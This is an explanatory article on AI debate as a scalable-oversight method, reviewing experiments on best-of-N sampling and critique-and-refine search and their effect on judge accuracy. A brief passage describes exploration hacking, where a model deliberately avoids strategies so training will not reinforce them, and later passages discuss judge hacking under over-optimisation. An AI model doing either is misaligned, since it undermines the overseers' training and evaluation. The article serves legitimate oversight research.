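# Best-of-N sampling and inference-time search in AI debate: what the experiments show

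## How AI debate is meant to expose false answers

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one. Debate is an approach to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers shape language models largely through feedback, and the models learn to produce whatever earns approval. If a rater cannot find the error in a forty-page proof, the rater will approve it. In a debate, the opposing model has an incentive to point out the error.

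Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Language models were too weak to try it at the time, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so the paper is mostly theory, with one toy experiment on images. Since 2024, researchers have run debates with large language models. They have also tried to strengthen the debaters with inference-time search, which uses extra computation to find a better argument without retraining the model. They wanted to know whether judges would choose the true answer more often when the debaters were stronger.

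### The game and the case for honesty

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so any increase in one debater's probability of winning is an equal decrease in the other's. Debaters learn by self-play, the method behind the Go program AlphaZero. Copies of one model play each other many times, and reinforcement learning makes the winning moves more likely. The debate is a way to train the model, and after training a user can ask a question and stop at the opening answer.

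Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. A judge who stopped reading there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a single debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is good evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go professionals gives an amateur a fair idea of who is better.

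The case for honesty rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A refutation shows that a specific claim or answer is false, for example by giving a contradicting quotation or a counterexample. If Alice defends a false answer, her case must contain a false statement or a bad inference, and Bob wins if he exposes it. Alice can foresee this, so she does better to open with the true answer, because Bob has no winning reply to it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If the central claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the game both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

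For a debate of two moves the logic fits in one line. Let $H(q,x,y)$ be 1 if the judge sides with Alice after question $q$, her argument $x$ and Bob's reply $y$. Alice can be sure of winning only if

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she has some argument that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add further alternating quantifiers. With optimal play and a number of moves polynomial in the size of the question, a judge capable only of quick, polynomial-time checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge inspecting a single argument with no opponent reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check.

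The example of counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must then state how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which also determines her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge can therefore catch the false total with some arithmetic and one simple check.

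Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one instead. If the honest side beats every liar, a debater free to choose would do best to be honest. Other versions replace the second answer with an attack on the first. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), have a proposer model solve a maths problem while a critic argues that the solution is wrong. The proposer earns the fraction $r$ of the judge's votes that go to it, and the critic earns $1-r$.

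### A refutation that nobody produces

This argument depends mostly on $\forall y$, which covers every reply Bob could make, while a real debate contains only the reply he does make. In the prime-counting game, for example, Bob has to know at each step which half of the range Alice has miscounted.

In an invented case with less to search, two debaters argue about why a captain in a story turned his ship around. They can read the story, but the judge cannot. Alice defends the false answer, that fuel was running out, and Bob defends the true one, a threatened mutiny. Bob could win by quoting a sentence from late in the story, "The tanks were still three-quarters full," which the judge would understand. Instead, he quotes two quarrels between the captain and his navigator, which fit the mutiny but don't rule out a fuel shortage. Alice quotes a sailor grumbling about fuel, and the judge picks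 her answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes real debates that went wrong in this way.

Irving and colleagues grant that no practical system will reach optimal play. They hope that debaters near the optimum will stay honest while "sometimes missing arguments", but they call this hope far from a solid argument. Part of the difficulty is computational. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observe that the original framework assumes an honest debater can simulate other AI systems for exponentially many steps, and they design protocols that need only a polynomial number. These protocols make the honest strategy computationally feasible, but a trained model may still not have learned it.

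In reinforcement learning, the model generates arguments, the judge rewards some of them, and the update makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training therefore cannot reinforce a winning argument that the model never generates, a problem called exploration failure. Suppose Bob would quote the sentence about the tanks once in 10,000 attempts, and training gives him 100 attempts at the question. The chance that he quotes it even once is about 1%. He may still learn to look for contradictions from other stories where they are easier to find, so the serious failures involve whole types of argument that a model hardly ever tries.

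Debate training can look complete when rewards level off and neither debater improves. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat these diminishing returns as some evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium, but not as evidence that the equilibrium is also approximately global. They are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A model can also fail to explore strategies without intending to.

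It also differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes (2020) raised in *Debate update* after trials with human debaters. In that problem, the dishonest side builds an argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Sampling Bob's replies a few more times would not help there, though it might help a good deal in the story of the captain.

Theory offers little guidance on whether training will produce the behavior the equilibrium requires. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, treat the gap between equilibrium incentives and what gradient-based training learns as a separate problem. As late as November 2026, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) described itself as the first formal study of learning through debate, and it includes cases where having the agents compete is worse than having them cooperate.

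### Search as a cheap substitute for training

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) points out that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have converged in training. Training large models against each other is expensive, and when it fails, it can be hard to tell whether the game or the training settings caused the failure. Inference-time search imitates one part of this training by shifting the debate towards arguments that win, as reinforcement learning does. A debater drafts several arguments, or revises a draft after criticism, and a scoring model keeps the version it rates most likely to persuade the judge.

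How much best-of-N sampling can recover depends on how rare the missing argument is. If Bob quotes the decisive sentence in 5% of his attempts, sixteen independent attempts will include it about 56% of the time. If he quotes it in one attempt in 10,000, sixteen attempts will include it less than 0.2% of the time. The scoring model must also give the highest score to an attempt that includes it.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* makes the strongest claim for using search in place of training. Search lets researchers test debate on frontier models without a training run or the noise of training settings, and the paper claims that success under search is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work. It is easy to accept that success under search is not sufficient, because long training may find weaknesses in a judge that a handful of samples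 would miss. The claim that it is necessary is more doubtful, because thousands of updates could teach a debater to look for contradictions that the untrained model almost never looks for, and a search over four or sixteen drafts would not reveal this.

Search directly tests debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The scoring model scores arguments from either side on how persuasive they are, so the debater with the false answer gets the same extra search as the debater with the true one. If the claim is correct, the extra search should help the true side more.

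### What the debaters know that the judge does not

Debate is useful only if the debaters have some advantage over the judge. Quanta Magazine quotes Irving asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Experimenters have given debaters this advantage in two ways.

In a hidden-text task, the debaters can read a source, usually a story or an article, but the judge sees only what they quote from it. Khan and colleagues' main experiments use questions of this type, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call "extractive". Software checks each quotation against the source, so a debater cannot pass off an invented line as verified. A debater can still leave out an inconvenient passage, and the judge then depends on the opponent to quote it. Debaters typically refute a claim by quoting a passage that contradicts it, which they find largely by searching the text.

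In a reasoning-gap task, the debaters and the judge have the same information, but the debaters reason better. These tasks usually use mathematics, logic or science questions, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues class as "closed" tasks. A debater might refute an answer by giving a counterexample or pointing out a faulty step in a derivation. The judge has to follow this reasoning, because software can't verify it the way it can verify a quotation. But the judge can also ignore the debaters and work out the answer alone, which leaves debate less room to help. Reasoning-gap tasks are closer to the situation that motivates scalable oversight, in which future systems may reason better than their supervisors as well as read more than them.

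### Measuring persuasion and measuring truth

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the true answer. A judge who guesses between two answers scores 50% on average. Khan and colleagues measure accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side wins by being the stronger debater.

The simplest measure of a debater's persuasiveness is its win rate, the fraction of debates in which the judge picks its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have the two debaters swap sides and average the results. A debater would then always score one half against a copy of itself, so win rates come from matches between different debaters.

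To put many debaters on one scale, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess. If debaters 1 and 2 have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%. Only differences matter, since the zero point is arbitrary.

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers, so they can measure the judge's accuracy as well as debaters' win rates and Elo ratings. But the method is meant for questions without an answer key. On those questions, a developer could tell from the judge's verdicts that debaters were winning more often, but not whether judges were right more often. Search also has only the verdicts to work from, so it optimises persuasiveness, which may or may not improve accuracy.

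A debater's skill at arguing the true side can differ from its skill at arguing the false side, so Khan and colleagues give each debater a separate Elo rating for each. When two copies of a debater argue opposite sides, the Elo formula converts the gap between those ratings into the expected judge accuracy. The figures below are invented.

| | True-side rating | False-side rating | Win rate against the original debater | Judge accuracy |
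|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debater | 50 | 0 | 50% | 57% |
| Search helps both sides equally | 150 | 100 | 64% | 57% |
| Search helps the true side more | 200 | 50 | 63% | 70% |

Someone who looked only at win rates would take the two searches for equals.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent and the judge may ask questions. They average the judge's accuracy over consultants with true answers and consultants with false ones. A judge who believed every consultant would score 100% on the first group, 0% on the second and 50% overall. Search can make a consultant more persuasive too, so the comparison helps isolate the opponent's contribution. Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note, because half the consultants argue for a false answer and no opponent rebuts them. A stricter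 test compares debate with the judge answering alone.

Higher judge accuracy does not by itself show that a debater refuted the false answer. Khan and colleagues warn that a model assigned a false answer sometimes concedes, which gives the judge the right answer without a refutation. The debater assigned the true answer may also win by being more fluent or using more quotations. Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. The experiments therefore need to show whether more search produced refutations that the debaters had been missing or made both sides more convincing, which neither Elo nor accuracy can establish alone.

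## How best-of-N and critique-and-refine choose an argument

If Bob, the honest debater in the story of the captain, uses best-of-16, a model called the selector scores his sixteen drafts. Its scores help determine whether the judge ever reads the sentence about the fuel tanks. Khan and colleagues call their method best-of-N, as do Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, but the two teams ask the selector different questions, and only Khan's team matches the selector to the judge.

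### Best-of-N against a dummy opponent

In Khan and colleagues' experiments a debate lasts three rounds, both debaters write at the same time, and each search covers a single turn:

1. The debater model writes N arguments from the same prompt. For N between 2 and 16 its temperature, the setting that controls how varied the drafts are, is 0.8. A debater that writes only one draft uses 0.4.
2. Software removes the debater's private reasoning and marks each quotation as verified or unverified.
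3. The software adds one draft to the transcript and fills the opponent's turn with a dummy reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. GPT-4-Turbo, the selector, reads the question, the two answers and this transcript, but not the story. It must reply A or B. The draft's score is the log probability that GPT-4-Turbo gives to the letter of the debater's own answer.
5. When every draft has a score, the debater uses the highest and discards the rest.

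A log probability of zero means certainty, and lower numbers mean less confidence. In one example from the paper, a debater argues that the narrator of a story does not regard a man named Gorb as a hero. One draft scores −0.00015 and another −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both scores are close to certainty because the dummy opponent offers no evidence. The choice between the drafts therefore depends on a small difference, and a real opponent might have reversed their ranking.

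The dummy stands in for the opponent's argument, which does not exist yet because the debaters write simultaneously. A first-round draft therefore has no opposing argument to refute. From the second round on, the transcript contains the opponent's earlier arguments, and a draft can score higher by refuting one of them.

Language-model judges also favour longer arguments, so an unconstrained search might pick the longest draft. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues ask for about 100 words and reject anything outside 70 to 150. They generate three candidates for every draft they need, so a best-of-16 turn starts from 48. If too few are an acceptable length, they fill the remaining places with rejected candidates, trimming any that are too long.

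### Choosing among four drafts directly

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues sample four arguments independently and list them in one prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also wrote the arguments, picks the most persuasive one for the debater to use. The rest of the prompt follows the judge's prompt, so on hidden-text tasks the selector, like the judge, doesn't see the article.

They departed from Khan and colleagues' method for three reasons. They could not get log probabilities from their debater model, they thought it more principled to compare the arguments with each other than with a dummy argument, and they suspected that the debater model would be the strongest judge of persuasiveness they had.

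Direct comparison avoids the crowding near 100%, but it returns only a winner and doesn't show how close the choice was. The order in which the arguments are listed may also affect the result. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and a model choosing among four arguments could do the same.

### Critique-and-refine

Unlike best-of-N, which samples repeatedly from the same prompt, critique-and-refine changes the prompt. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debater writes an argument, and a critic model that can read the story writes several criticisms of it, each with at most two bullet points. A selector that cannot read the story then answers Y or N to whether each criticism would help the debater. The debater receives the criticism with the highest log probability for Y and rewrites the argument.

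The two methods can be combined. The debater drafts N arguments, and the selector picks one. The critic then writes C criticisms of that argument, and the selector picks one of those. Finally, the debater writes N revisions, and the selector picks the final argument. This takes $2N+C$ calls to the debater and critic, so four drafts and eight criticisms take 16 calls, as many as best-of-16. The count excludes scoring calls and the spare candidates that Khan and colleagues generate to satisfy the word limit. They found that best-of-N alone produced more persuasive debaters than the combined method at equal counts.

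Criticism could still find arguments that repeated sampling would miss. A critic that rereads the story for better evidence might find the sentence about the tanks at once, even if Bob almost never quotes it. Khan and colleagues' prompt tells the critic that finding better quotes is its most important task. But critics sometimes misquoted the story, and the selector can't check their suggestions against it.

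Debaters assigned the false answer use the same loop. When the story contains no supporting quotation, the critic is prompted to suggest a strategic argument that doesn't need one. Criticism sometimes backfired, because the critic might demand something that a debater with a false answer could not provide, and the debater conceded more often than it did without a critic. Debaters on the false side were also more likely to mention the critique in their public argument, which would have given the judge a clue unrelated to the evidence. Khan and colleagues rewrote their prompts to discourage concessions and rejected drafts that contained the word "critique".

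### Matching the selector to the judge

A debater wins by persuading the judge, so the search works best when the selector and the judge respond to the same arguments. Khan and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4-Base as the selector while GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge. Judge accuracy fell, and the trend of higher accuracy with stronger debaters became less clear. GPT-4-Base has a strong bias towards one answer position, so some of the loss may come from its being a poor selector, not just from its being a different model from the judge.

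One match in Khan and colleagues' tournament also suggests that best-of-N arguments do better when the judge is the model that selected them. A best-of-4 version of Claude 2.1 met a version that used sixteen criticisms. GPT-4-Turbo, which had selected the best-of-4 arguments, sided with the best-of-4 debater 57% of the time. On the same transcripts, Claude 2.1 sided with it 55% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 48%. This is only one match, but Khan and colleagues also suspect that a mismatch between selector and judge explains why Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked Claude's best-of-N debaters lower than GPT-4-Turbo did. All three judges were still more accurate with stronger debaters, so the gains persisted under the other judges.

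Even when one model is both selector and judge, the two tasks differ slightly. As selector, GPT-4-Turbo reads a dummy opponent and replies with a single letter, while as judge it reads a real opponent and writes out its reasoning before answering.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues use a selector that is stronger than most of their judges, which include GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. A stronger selector is more likely to recognise a sound proof, but it may choose an argument that the judge cannot follow. A selector matched to the judge avoids that problem, but it will also favour arguments that fool that judge.

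### How far selection moves a debater

Arcadia Alignment uses a formula that gives the effect of best-of-n for any n without generating new arguments each time. Suppose the selector has ranked a pool of $K$ arguments from 1, the lowest, to $K$, the highest. Best-of-n draws $n$ of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the highest. It therefore selects the argument of rank $r$ with probability

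$$\left(\frac{r}{K}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{K}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above $r$. The second is the probability that every draw ranks below $r$, in which case the argument was never drawn. In a pool of 50, the size Arcadia Alignment generates, best-of-10 selects the top argument 18% of the time, one of the top five 65% of the time, and the argument of rank 25 0.03% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so a selector that scores a refutation slightly below an empty attack does as much damage as one that scores it far below, provided no other argument scores between them.

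To compare searches of different sizes, researchers ask how far each one moves a model from its ordinary behaviour. They usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each argument, take the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before, and then average the logarithm of this ratio over the arguments that the search selects. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If no two scores tie, best-of-N makes an argument at quantile $u$ of the selector's ranking $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, and the average works out to

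$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This distance is about 0.6 nats for N=4, 1.8 for N=16 and 2.5 for N=32. Distances add across rounds, so a debater that runs best-of-16 in each of three rounds moves about 5.5 nats. The distance grows slowly because the ratio $Nu^{N-1}$ never exceeds $N$, which means best-of-16 can make an argument at most sixteen times as likely as it was before selection, however good the selector is.

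### Over-optimisation

A selector's score is only a proxy for what researchers care about, and optimizing hard for the score can make the real outcome worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in GPT-3 models that followed instructions and did not debate. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model, a network that scores responses, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, ran best-of-n with a proxy as the selector, and then scored the winning responses with the gold model.

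As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n was

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the search helps at first and $\beta$ sets how fast the harm builds up, so the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Gold scores were higher when the proxy was larger or had more training data.

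Some of the shortfall is plain selection on noise. Suppose a draft's score is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. The draft with the top score probably had lucky noise. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the part of an unusually high score that reflects quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If noise and quality have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is not real. Such noise makes search less effective but does not reduce quality on average, because a higher score still predicts higher quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they saw must have a further cause, such as noise with a different distribution or features that the proxy wrongly rewards.

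*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also finds that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. Khan and colleagues' word limits guard against judges favouring an argument for its length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a selector can support given the data behind it. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested best-of-N alongside another method of optimisation. The gain in true reward grew roughly in proportion to

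$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,D\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and $D$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $D$ passes roughly $\ln M$, further search brings little and risks over-optimisation. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, which increases the attainable gain by about 41%.

These formulas do not give a safe N for debate. The selectors in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues are prompted language models, with no set of training comparisons to count as $M$. In debate, the selector also approximates the judge, who in turn approximates the truth, and matching the selector to the judge narrows only the first gap. Over-optimisation would then appear as judge hacking, with win rates rising while correctness stays flat or falls. Arcadia Alignment saw this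 at N as low as 10 in some settings without a critic, where a model searched for solutions that a weak judge would approve. The same N could be safer in a debate, because the opponent may be able to expose an argument that merely looks good.

### Sampled, selected and believed

Search exposes a false answer only if the debater samples a valid refutation, the selector ranks it first, and the refutation then moves the judge. If each sample contains a refutation with probability $p$, at least one of N independent samples contains one with probability

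$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p=2\%$ this is 8% at N=4 and 28% at N=16. The formula applies to one question at a time, and using an average $p$ over many questions overstates how much search helps. Suppose the debater finds a refutation in 20% of its attempts on one question in ten and never finds one on the other nine. The average is still 2%, but sixteen samples produce a refutation on only about 10% of the questions.

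Arcadia Alignment published critiques of computer programs that show both kinds of question. One program was meant to calculate how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a centre joined to two endpoints, it outputs 6. A weak critique also gave 6, so it missed the error, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4 and called this a counterexample, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique had therefore identified an input on which the program fails but miscalculated the correct output. On another problem, even the strongest critique named a plausible flaw but included no input that triggered it, and the program gave the right answer on all its worked examples.

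A sampled refutation must still outscore every other draft to be chosen. Suppose it scores 0.70, while empty attacks score uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9. The refutation outscores a single empty attack two times in three, but it outscores three with probability $(2/3)^3$, or 30%, and fifteen with probability $(2/3)^{15}$, or 0.2%. The average empty attack scores only 0.6, but the highest score among them tends to rise as more are sampled.

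These two conditions pull in opposite directions as N grows. Let $q$ be the probability that an empty attack scores below the refutation. The debater ends up using a refutation with probability

$$\bigl[p+(1-p)q\bigr]^N-\bigl[(1-p)q\bigr]^N.$$

The first term covers every case in which no empty attack outscores a refutation, and the second removes the cases with no refutation at all. With $p=2\%$ and the same range of empty attacks, the results are:

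| N | Samples include a refutation | Debater uses it, if it scores 0.70 | Debater uses it, if it scores 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 8% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| 16 | 28% | 0.07% | 7.6% |

Best-of-16 is far worse than taking the first draft when the refutation scores 0.70, but nearly four times better when it scores 0.85. If best-of-16 fails to help, that result alone doesn't show whether the debater lacked refutations or the selector discarded them.

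Khan and colleagues found that the gap between the highest and lowest ratings among sixteen drafts was wider for debaters with false answers. They interpreted this as best-of-N filtering out the many poor arguments for a false answer. The false side may also gain more from selection, since its best draft scores further above its typical one.

The judge must then accept the refutation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined twelve debates on logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In eleven, the judge itself made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. Further sampling would help there only if it produced a clearer explanation of the flaw. Presentation can also undermine a sound point. Arcadia Alignment's critics, which ran without private reasoning, often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then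 the judge had grown suspicious.

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study erred in 12% of debates. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of those errors, and the story often contained a line that would have plainly disproved the opponent's claim. Inattentive judges contributed to 25%, and some errors had more than one cause. The debaters used best-of-16, but Khan and colleagues analyzed only the finished transcripts, which omit the fifteen rejected drafts from each turn. If the decisive line was missing from all sixteen drafts, more sampling or a critic might have found it. If it was in a draft that the selector rejected, more sampling could have made matters worse.

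## Debates over a text the judge cannot see

Khan and colleagues ran the first large test of whether search by the debaters makes a judge more accurate. They used only the questions in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, that are about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and a typical one is about 7,000 tokens long, or roughly 5,000 words.

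Khan and colleagues chose questions that have clear answers but are hard to answer quickly. They kept a question only if every test reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds did. QuALITY offers four answers to each question, and the debates use the correct one and the false one that readers found most tempting. The story usually contains passages that seem to support the tempting false answer, so the debater defending that answer is less likely to concede.

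Each debater may write up to 150 words in each of the three rounds, so the judge reads at most 900 words. Khan and colleagues instruct the debaters to explain the background in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. They tell the judge to trust only quotations that the software has verified. The model judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones until the researchers explained this rule in more detail. Model judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so they read every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

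### Accuracy with best-of-16

When GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters with best-of-16 and acted as judge, it chose the true answer 76% of the time. Human judges reached 88% with the same debaters.

| What the judge has to go on | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

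GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without help, about what guessing would give, so it had not simply memorised the stories in training. It scored 92.5% when it could read the story, and debate closed about 60% of the gap between the two scores. The experiment did not include human judges who could read the story. QuALITY's own readers scored 89% on its hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expect people to do at least as well on their stricter selection of questions. If so, human judges who read 900 words of argument did almost as well as people would after reading the story.

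The model judge's figures come from only the 47 questions used in the main human trial. On a larger set of 400, debate again beat consultancy with every model judge that Khan and colleagues tried. They also made GPT-4-Turbo a more accurate judge without changing the debaters. Taking the majority of three verdicts on the same debate raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, and showing it a few example debates with the right answers raised it by about 6.

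### The growing advantage of the true side

To test whether more persuasive debaters lead to better verdicts, Khan and colleagues created twenty debaters of different strengths. They used four models (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo) and varied the amount of best-of-N and critique-and-refine. The debaters competed in a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records, and each faced four opponents. Every match covered 291 questions, with each debater arguing both sides. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

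The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and there was a strong positive correlation between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy. The correlation also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, although GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three throughout. By the Elo formula, an accuracy of 76% corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for the true side.

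Debate's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, predicts this pattern. But Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence about optimal play. All their models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and such models may defend a false answer weakly or concede. But a draft that concedes should get a poor score, so best-of-N should discard it. Concessions could therefore explain the true side's advantage, but they are a weaker explanation for why that advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive.

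### More drafts or a better model

A debater in the tournament could be stronger because it used more search or because it ran on a better model. Khan and colleagues found that the choice of model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness, and their match results allow a rough comparison of the two effects. The table gives the win rate of the debater named first. One of the three judges, GPT-4-Turbo, had also selected the arguments, while the other two read the same transcripts afterwards.

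| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: best-of-16 v. one draft | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-4 v. one draft | 60% | 59% | 55% |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-16 v. best-of-4 | 56% | 52% | 55% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16 v. best-of-4 | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-32 v. best-of-16 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one draft v. Claude 2.1, one draft | 58% | 61% | 58% |
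| Claude 2.1, one draft v. GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 58% | 50% | 47% |

With 291 questions argued from both sides, a result two or three points from 50% could easily be due to chance. Choosing from sixteen drafts clearly helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only brought it roughly level with a single draft from Claude 2.1, and GPT-4-Turbo as judge still preferred Claude.

Chaining the results of such matches with the Elo formula puts the two effects on one scale. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, going from one draft to best-of-16 adds about 210 points to GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating, 110 to Claude 2.1's and 70 to GPT-4-Turbo's, so weaker models gained more from search. The last figure is the least certain, because no match paired GPT-4-Turbo with one draft against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N alone. With one draft each, GPT-3.5-Turbo is about 325 points behind GPT-4-Turbo, so even with sixteen drafts it would still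 trail GPT-4-Turbo with one by more than 100 points.

Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond best-of-16. They suspect that the higher temperature they used for best-of-32 made the drafts too varied. The plateau may begin earlier, since best-of-16 beat best-of-8 in only 50.4% of debates.

Critique-and-refine helped less than best-of-N sampling. GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen criticisms beat plain GPT-4-Turbo in only 50.4% of debates and lost to best-of-4 in 57%. Khan and colleagues infer that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument. Giving Claude 2.1 eight examples of past debates to imitate, with the winners labelled, raised its rating slightly. Giving it 32 lowered the rating, and both versions were far less persuasive than best-of-8.

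These figures all measure persuasiveness, and the effect of search on accuracy is harder to isolate. When Khan and colleagues plot only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rises with the debaters' win rate, but the plot combines two models, one of which is stronger even without search. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael describe the trend as ambiguous for models at the level of GPT-4. The trend is less clear with GPT-4-Base as the selector, but this result is also hard to interpret because Khan and colleagues reused the debaters' ratings from the original tournament, and a different selector may have changed how persuasive each debater was.

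The results from the twenty debaters are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that more capable models hold more informative debates than for the claim that more search makes one model's debates more informative. The second claim matters for using search as a substitute for training, since training also starts from a single model.

### Human judges

For the human trials, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21 as judges after a training week and a test week. They selected them by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They did not use accuracy, because a developer supervising answers that nobody can check would not know it. In the main trial the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and they were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds did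 not change the judges' accuracy.

The judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. When they read a fixed transcript, they were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. Pooling up to six verdicts on a question and weighting them by confidence raised debate accuracy to 95–98%.

These trials provide little evidence that search caused the high scores. Before the main trial, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller ones with GPT-4 or GPT-4-Turbo debaters, and accuracy in debates with fixed transcripts was between 86% and 92% in all seven. The first used GPT-4 without search, others used best-of-4, criticism or both, and the main trial used best-of-16. The questions changed each time, and the instructions and word limits often did too, so a gain of a few points from search could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

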